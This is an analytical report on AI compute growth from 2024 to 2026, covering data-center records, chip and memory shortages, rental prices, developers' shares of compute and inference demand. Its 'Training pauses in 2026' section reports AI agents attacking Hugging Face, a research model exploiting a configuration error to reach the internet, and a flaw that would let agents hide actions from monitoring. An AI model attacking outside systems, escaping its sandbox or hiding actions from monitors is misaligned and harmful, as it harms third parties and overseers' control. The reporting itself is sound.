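| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

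The record grew more than ninefold in under two years. Epoch AI's fitted trend is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every seven months. The trend is uncertain because it rests on only about ten data points. Epoch AI expects its estimates for a record site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true date about 80 percent of the time. When it repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors of this sort, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

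Measured from the 760,000 that Meta had built by May 2026, the plans imply a doubling every eight months or so. Measured from the 1.1 million planned for July 2026, reaching 3.7 million in January 2028 means a slower doubling, about every ten months, but that calculation starts from a month when the record was expected to jump. New records also arrive unevenly. Epoch AI expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then three much larger sites within about three months. If Hyperion opens on schedule, it will be some 30 percent below the trend line, which would by then be at about 5.3 million. This gap might be the start of a slowdown, but construction delays and measurement errors could easily produce one that large.

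A single site's capacity limits the size of the training run that a developer can keep in one place. By December 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications. Epoch AI has also worked out how a developer might spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

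### Plans and delays

Companies had planned far more data center capacity than they had built. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but in April 2026 only 0.3 gigawatts were operating, all in Abilene, Texas. Six more American sites were under construction. Another Stargate site, in the United Arab Emirates, was due to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million in January 2028. That spring, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment, though it probably would not derail the buildout.

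Meta's Hyperion has the most ambitious schedule. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to have no working capacity at the start of December and 3.7 million H100-equivalents 13 months later. Meta has built a smaller site quickly before. Its Prometheus site went from no capacity in September 2025 to 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026, but Hyperion would be almost five times as large.

There is little evidence on whether the June schedule has slipped. In November 2026 Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center. That fits the forecast that nothing much larger would open before late 2027, but it doesn't show whether Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million on time. There were clear delays elsewhere, including Microsoft's missing capacity and the late data center that caused Arcee to lose its deal. The very largest projects need the most of everything, so they are probably vulnerable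 to delays too.

### Buying speed

Colossus 1 is the best-known case of a developer spending money to avoid the usual delays. In 2024 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. The company says this took 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in mobile gas generators. By February 2025 the company had doubled the site's capacity.

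The 122 days are less extraordinary than they sound because the factory already had a roof. Epoch AI's default from a finished roof to first operation is 150 days, and Colossus 1 beat that by only four weeks. It saved most of its time by buying an existing building instead of constructing one, and by using the generators instead of waiting for a new power line. Both delays could be avoided by spending more.

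A developer would pay so much for power because delay wastes expensive equipment. As a rough calculation, if everything in a $38 billion, one-gigawatt data center wore out after five years, each month of delay would waste about $630 million of its value. Even if temporary generators doubled the site's first-year running cost of $0.9 billion, they would pay for themselves by bringing the site into use six weeks sooner. The gain is larger for a developer with customers waiting.

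This method works less well when everyone tries it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, explains why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. AI companies are asking for many times more gas turbines from an industry whose sales were flat for a decade. The manufacturers have to decide whether the new demand will last before they build more factories. Until they build them, a company that pays more for a turbine mostly gets it ahead of another buyer.

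### Power and permission

Power is a key constraint on AI data centers, according to Epoch AI, which says a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, more slowly than the record for computing capacity. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt at record sites rose about 40 percent a year. Better chips ease the power problem, but most of the growth in computing capacity still required more electricity.

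Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he lacked "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling, to plug chips into. In February 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said power, land and supply chains were the constraints that worried him most. Tunguz, a technology investor, collected both remarks on his blog.

Others think the power shortage is exaggerated. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. Anthropic projected in July 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. At Patel's rate, adding 50 gigawatts would take two and a half years, so the country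 as a whole could just about keep up.

National power totals don't help a developer whose own site has no grid connection. Power is also the step where money helps least, because public authorities decide who may connect to the grid, who may build and who may burn gas. In Memphis, residents and environmental groups objected to the exhaust from Colossus 1's generators and argued that the company had been running them without the required permits. A state can also delay many projects at once, as Texas did in August 2026 when it paused grid approvals for data centers. A developer can't pay to get around such a pause. It can generate its own power or move to another state, but both take time.

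### Processors and packaging

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers and cuts them into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Other companies make HBM, a fast memory built in stacks. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a method it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

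Advanced logic dies, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the shortage of logic dies was easier to escape. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies, most of which go into phones, PCs and network equipment. The four could have obtained enough logic dies to double their production of AI chips by outbidding phone makers for another 12 percent of the supply. They had few other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so they had to wait for new capacity.

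Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly everything that TSMC's CoWoS lines could produce. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but outside estimates put it at roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is almost a fivefold increase in two years, and by late 2025 the four designers' share of capacity had fallen to 80–85 percent. Supply barely responded to spending within a few months but responded strongly within two years.

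New processor factories cost much more. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers still wanted more. Heim says TSMC has good reason to be careful, because a chip factory that runs below about 80 percent of capacity could ruin its owner. TSMC would be left with the factory if a developer overestimated demand and cancelled its order for the following year.

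Epoch AI expects processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and AI chips will take a growing share of the most advanced production. AI companies will then have fewer other customers to outbid for capacity, so processor supply will limit them much as packaging supply did in 2024.

### The memory shortage

Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in early 2025, and in the second half of the year they bought almost all of it. Part of the jump came from China's exit from the market. China had been a large buyer until the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. China's exit would have raised the four American companies' share even if they had bought no more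 memory than before. But they were also buying much more, and all three manufacturers had effectively sold out.

AI chips need so much memory because they have to read a language model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so one full reading takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A faster processor would not shorten that time, because it would still have to wait for the data. The operator can spread the reading time over many users by answering them together, but then the memory must also hold a record of each user's conversation, which grows with the conversation's length.

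Each generation of chips therefore carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates how this changed the cost of the parts in AI chips:

| Part | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

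Total spending on these parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of the spending probably rose too, but the size of that rise is less certain because the shares are estimates. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share in late 2025 could have been from 60 to 67 percent. If Epoch AI's errors for all the parts combined in the worst possible way, the range would widen to 54–73 percent, which overlaps with the range for early 2024.

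Prices also suggest that high-bandwidth memory is in short supply. Tunguz (2026) reported in August that the price of HBM3e, the current generation, had risen 20 percent and that forecasters expected the price of HBM4, the next generation, to double. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the lithography machines in them. They have evidently found that they can't get more memory by bidding higher for existing output.

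Memory makers are expanding, but according to Heim they lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which they make chips. Only a few companies can build such factories, and all are fully booked. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, and The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that demand for HBM will probably exceed supply for at least three years.

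Software can relieve some of the pressure, but an improvement in one part of the system often leaves another part as the limit. Memory makers' share prices fell briefly in March 2026 when Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the amount of memory AI needs. The shortage remained, and it was spreading to ordinary processors (CPUs). Morgan Stanley estimates that AI agents need one CPU for every GPU to coordinate their work, while chatbots need one for every 12 GPUs.

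### Chip sales and the installed stock

Despite these shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's estimates. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin, but its accounts for the quarter that ended in July 2026 did not yet include any Rubin sales. In the next quarter, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and faster chip models accounted for the rest of the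 increase.

Other figures for the growth of AI computing are higher because they measure the stock of chips already in use. In 2025 the stock tripled, while the amount of new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI. If S is the stock at the start of a year and F the amount added during it, and few old chips go out of use, the stock grows by a factor of

1 + F ÷ S.

Suppose the stock of compute was 5 units at the start of 2025 and chipmakers added 10 that year, making 15. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, they come to 25 units in 2026 and 62.5 in 2027. The stock grows 2.7-fold to 40 in 2026 and 2.6-fold to 102.5 in 2027. After a surge in sales such as the one in 2023, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for several years and slows to the same rate only gradually, so anyone who tracks only the stock will notice a slowdown in sales late.

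The totals are less certain than the growth rates might suggest. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all AI chips delivered so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100-equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts, excluding power for servers and buildings. By June, Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold through 2025 was 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Sales in late 2025 may explain some of the difference.

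These numbers are evidence against the claim that more investment would help little. The five hyperscalers' capex had been growing by about 70 percent a year, while the computing power sold grew by about 150 percent. If shortages had absorbed the extra money, computing power would have grown more slowly than spending. Instead, buyers were getting more for each dollar, mainly because each new generation of chips is faster. Not all capex goes to chips, and buyers would probably have got even more without shortages, but the growth in spending still produced a great deal of additional computing power.

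### The price of a GPU-hour

In 2026 the shortage showed up more clearly in rental prices. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, while the world's capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Rents for older chips normally fall, but over the year they rose. About 30 percent is a reasonable middle figure for the increase, which depended heavily on the chip and the contract.

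Digital Citizen, a technology site, reports that the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by the summer, an increase of up to half. The newer B200 rose 10 to 20 percent, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In the spring, Tunguz reported that the price of a B200 had jumped 48 percent in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. The two series differ in both price level and growth, probably because a chip's price can vary widely with the provider, the length of the contract and whether the provider may take the chip back at short notice. Short-notice rents for the B200 were flat by August.

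Over a longer period, the changes in rental prices are more mixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which uses the posted prices of 75 providers, found that the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that increase must come from more expensive models joining the group. The price of chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100 and A100, rose only 19 percent, from $1.35 to $1.60, and the price of still older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Posted prices leave out the long private contracts under which large developers rent, so they are a better guide to what a small company pays.

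High rents ration the existing chips, and they also make it worthwhile to keep old chips running and open new factories, so today's prices help determine supply in 2028. A memory maker will build only if it expects prices to stay high enough for long enough. Earlier gluts left memory makers less confident of that, which is one reason supply responds slowly.

### The tightest step

It is fairly clear that advanced packaging limited chip production at the start of 2025 and memory limited it for the rest of the year. Processors were easier to get because AI companies could outbid other users. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from company revenues and the parts in each chip from published specifications, so any single percentage might be wrong. But the gap between AI's share of packaging and memory (more than 90 percent) and its share of logic dies (about 12 percent) is too large for such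 errors to explain.

It is harder to tell whether chips or buildings are the tighter limit. If chips were, we would expect finished data centers to stand half empty. If power and buildings were, chips would pile up in warehouses and chipmakers would have trouble raising prices. Nadella's complaint suggests that Microsoft, at least, was limited more by power and buildings than by chips when he made it. A company that has secured its chips years in advance may well run out of buildings first, while a smaller one with a good site might not be able to get chips.

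In 2026 memory was probably the tightest constraint for the industry. All three manufacturers had sold out, prices were rising, customers were offering to pay for factories, and every leading AI chip needed HBM. Patel also considers memory and processors the main limits and expects American power supply to keep up. However, Pichai still described Alphabet as supply constrained that summer without singling out memory. No one has measured shortages of power connections and permits as carefully as Epoch AI has measured shortages of chip parts, and Epoch AI's data leave out racks and network equipment, so a shortage there could go unnoticed.

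The Information introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda by calling capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck, arguing that infrastructure can take years to finance and build. All three companies have to borrow heavily before they can rent out chips, so capital could well be their tightest limit. It is much less likely to have been the limit for Alphabet, which raised all the money it needed and was still short of capacity.

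The shortages differ most in how long they last. A developer can save a year or more by using an existing building and a set of generators. TSMC needed about two years to increase its packaging capacity fivefold. New memory will take until 2028 or later if current forecasts are right. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he knew of "no relief until 2028".

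## How total compute is divided

If memory stays scarce until 2028, factories will limit how fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow. A single training run can still grow faster than that stock, because its developer can take a larger share of the world's chips or put a larger share of its own chips into the run. In symbols,

C = W × s × f,

where C is the run's training compute, W is the work that all the world's AI chips could do while the run lasts, s is the developer's share of those chips, and f is the fraction of its share that goes into the run. Neither s nor f can exceed 100 percent.

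The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster than the world's total AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. An older Epoch AI estimate has total capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The periods differ, but since 5 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.5, the product s × f must have grown by about half each year, unless longer runs or better use of the chips made up some of the difference.

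In 2025, the world still had enough AI compute for much larger training runs. The largest run with a public estimate, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At full rated speed, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of that year could have done that much arithmetic in less than five hours. A day and a half is more realistic, because training often uses 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the rated speed, and achieves perhaps a quarter of that halved speed. Spread over 100 days, a run of that size would take about 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute.

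### Who uses the chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

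In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gave newer estimates of the compute that each of five developers uses, regardless of who owns it.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
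| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million |

The central estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to 3.6 million, which is 22 percent of 16 million or 30 percent of 12 million. The newer data therefore hardly change the range published in May. The total for all five developers is 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the larger total. Most of the world's AI compute was used instead to choose posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers and smaller AI developers, and run models for images, biology and robotics, though no one has a full breakdown.

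The OpenAI figure starts from the company's own disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs some 690,000 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s is worth 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mix averages about 890 per megawatt. After small corrections to the disclosed power figure, this gives

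1,950 megawatts × 890 ≈ 1.74 million.

The delay between sale and use also affects this estimate, because a longer delay means that fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were GB200s. The model also includes a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts cover cooling and other overheads, which would leave less for computing. The estimate can be checked against OpenAI's cloud spending, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. At that year's rental prices, this implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, close to the first figure.

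Estimates for the other developers rest on weaker evidence, except those for SpaceXAI, whose parent company has published details of its data centers. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts come from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to distort the figure. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are Google TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which cost less than Nvidia's.

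Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, and the difficulty is to work out how many go to their frontier AI divisions. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Its finance chief said that around half of its AI compute served Google Cloud, which rents out chips but also runs Google DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

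0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) identifies Google DeepMind and Meta as the most uncertain cases. DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The evidence for Meta is even thinner, and the documentation describes its range for the split between frontier AI and advertising as "pretty rough".

A developer's compute could also include the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Adding such chips would raise the three developers' share of world compute by up to about five percentage points. It makes sense to leave them out of a forecast of training runs, because OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

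### How long the share can rise

The five developers' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew 4.9-fold if OpenAI's is estimated from its power capacity in both years, or fourfold if it is estimated from its cloud bill, which implies a larger fleet at the end of 2024. Under either estimate, both companies' share of the world's chips grew.

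That can continue only for a few years. If a group of developers starts with a share s₀ and multiplies its compute by g each year while the world multiplies its own by G, the group's share after t years is

s₀ × (g ÷ G)^t.

In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their share therefore rises by a third each year, to 27 percent after one year, 47 percent after three and 84 percent after five. About seven months later, they would need every AI chip on Earth. The limit would come sooner if other leading developers grew as fast. All five leading developers together held 38 percent at the end of 2025, and at the same growth rate they would reach 80 percent in a little over two and a half years.

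In practice the ceiling is well below 100 percent, because Meta's advertising systems earn the money that pays for its chips and many cloud customers have multi-year contracts. The calculation also assumes that the leading developers can keep paying for fourfold growth. OpenAI appears to be planning slightly slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025. Better chips would make its computing capacity grow faster than its power capacity.

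Once the leading developers can't take a larger share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Their growth will then slow unless the whole industry builds faster. To keep the world's stock growing fourfold a year, annual additions would also have to grow about fourfold. In 2025, additions grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers' capex rose by 70 percent, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much new compute as the year before. Even if compute per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.6). Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

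Progress would continue during such a slowdown. With flat spending, the stock of chips would still grow for years, because companies would add better chips faster than old ones wore out. Developers could also keep training new models with the compute they had. Software's share of any further gains would rise, as the 2023 comment predicted, but probably several years later than the reader expected and only once a few developers had most of the chips.

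### Renting a rival's data center

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In its list of record-breaking data centers, Epoch AI now gives SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

The deal gave Anthropic extra capacity equal to nearly a quarter of what it was using at the end of 2025, without having to wait for a new building, a power connection or new chips. SpaceXAI gave up the same amount, so the world's total did not change. By mid-2026 its parent company, SpaceX, had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the two Colossus data centers, but only about 1.1 million of them were left for SpaceXAI.

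Anthropic seems to have paid a high price for the speed. If the whole $15 billion a year were for Colossus 1, the rent would be about $6 an hour for each H100-equivalent, at least twice what H100s were renting for elsewhere. The actual premium is smaller, since the price also covers an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. Even Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. A third customer, the AI start-up Reflection, pays $150 million a month.

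Such payments relieved Anthropic's shortage almost at once. They don't immediately add to the industry's total compute, but they can help fund more data centers, which may ease the industry's shortage later. The three deals would bring SpaceX almost $28 billion a year before subtracting the cost of running the rented machines. That is nearly three-quarters of the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to around 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

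### Experiments and final training runs

A developer can also enlarge a training run without acquiring more chips by moving chips from its other work. Developers use compute mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers, and for R&D, which means making new models. R&D includes the final training run that produces the released model, small experiments to find out which methods work, generating training data, and training full-sized models that the company never sells.

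Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about half of its total compute spending. In 2024, R&D took about $5 billion of a $6.8 billion cloud bill, or nearly three-quarters. Total compute spending grew 2.4-fold between the two years, while R&D compute spending grew only about 1.6-fold. The estimates for the two years come from separate analyses, so the exact drop in R&D's share is uncertain, but a drop makes sense for a company whose products were gaining customers.

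Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
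|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

None of the companies published the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI calculated it from the number of operations used to train each model. It divided that number by the operations one chip actually performs in an hour to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, working at 25 percent of that peak, takes about 11 million GPU-hours and costs $22 million at $2 an hour. Because companies train models months before releasing them, Epoch AI matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

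MiniMax's figure is the least certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost and may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for only about 12 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. The comparison is also based on spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. Chips in a final run work almost continuously, while chips assigned to experiments often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. Still, at OpenAI, the share of operations would have to be several times the share of spending for final runs to be the main use of R&D compute.

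In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about 7 percent of its compute spending ($500 million out of $6.8 billion). In principle, it could have made them several times larger with the chips it already had. But it would have had to give up experiments that researchers use to decide what to put into the next run, or turn away customers whose payments help finance the chips. In 2025, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The size of a company's largest training run is therefore a poor measure of how much compute the company has.

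### The pull of inference

Serving tokens to customers has become the strongest competing use of the chips. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun, because demand was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to meet it only 3.4-fold. The supply estimate comes from a detailed model, but the demand estimate is much rougher.

The model asks how many tokens the world could produce if Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, did nothing but run the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. A chip serves a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens at once, and then writes the answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits the reading, while memory speed mostly limits the writing. An operator can therefore read the next batch of prompts while the memory is busy with the current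 answers, and the time for a batch is whichever is longer, the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, one rack of 72 GB200 chips needs, in milliseconds, about

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B).

With 100 users, the memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 150, so the processors are idle most of the time. The two times are equal at 869 users, when the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that point makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's output.

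Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. After also allowing for a common shortcut, where a small language model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, it estimated about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Across all the racks, that comes to about 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for prompts of 25,000, and 0.5 billion for prompts of 128,000. AI agents tend to have the longest prompts because they work through long tasks and must keep rereading what they have done.

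Capacity grows 3.4-fold a year if the model and the length of the prompts stay fixed. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower of these two rates limits how fast capacity grows.

The demand estimate relies on the number of tokens that Google processes and on a worldwide total from the research firm Exponential View, both of which grew about tenfold in a year. But neither source gives the size of the models that produced the tokens, and a small model can produce many tokens with little compute. Prices also fell for many models, which alone would have raised use. A more basic problem is that both sources count only the tokens companies supplied, not the requests that went unmet. If supply grew tenfold while the capacity to run any given model grew only 3.4-fold, companies must have switched to smaller or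 more efficient models, moved chips from other work, or used chips that had been idle.

The totals do not point to a shortage either. Exponential View estimates worldwide use at about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both prompts and output. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, that is less than 0.6 billion output tokens a second, compared with a capacity of 20 billion. The actual gap is much smaller, because the chips behind that capacity also train models and run advertising systems, and the leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Even so, the case for a shortage depends mainly on growth rates and the spread of agents.

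Epoch AI also tried to estimate potential demand from software engineers, who use AI more than almost anyone else. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second. A range that wide isn't much use for predicting a shortage, and most employers can't pay what Apple pays. The rising rents for old chips in 2026 are better evidence that demand exceeded supply, as are Anthropic's decisions to cut customers' quotas at busy hours and reward use at other times.

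The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than the May estimate suggested. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. The new measure is based on an index that compares chips by their memory, their connections to other chips and their arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory and connections matter for agents because, as SemiAnalysis explains, operators have to move part of a long conversation to slower storage and fetch it back efficiently when a chip's fast memory is full.

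Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that each unit of rated compute could do almost 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier. Counts of H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they understate how fast this part of the supply is growing. But if demand for agents really grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity still more than doubles each year. That would give developers a strong reason to serve customers with chips they might otherwise use for training.

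### Training pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some frontier training because they did not trust their own safeguards, rather than for lack of money or hardware.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

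OpenAI began a second pause around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked and disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models.

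Eleven days is about 3 percent of a year. At OpenAI's planned 2026 spending of $50 billion, that comes to roughly $1.5 billion of compute, and the pause affected only part of it because serving customers takes a large share. These interruptions were small compared with the months of delay that a late building or a missing power connection can cause, though they affected the most advanced models.

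OpenAI's frontier training was running again in late October, but more pauses are possible. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

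## Forecasts of compute growth and how they have fared

Forecasters of training compute have disagreed mostly about what could slow its growth for years: a shortage of power, chips or data, or investors who want to see results before they pay for a much larger machine. An eleven-day pause hardly affects a forecast that runs to 2030.

### The largest feasible run

Epoch AI estimated the physical limits on the growth of training compute in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,100 (4⁶), to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size would exceed GPT-4's by as large a factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. Epoch AI asked whether the world could supply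 enough power, chips and data for such a run by 2030, and whether the chips could finish it in time.

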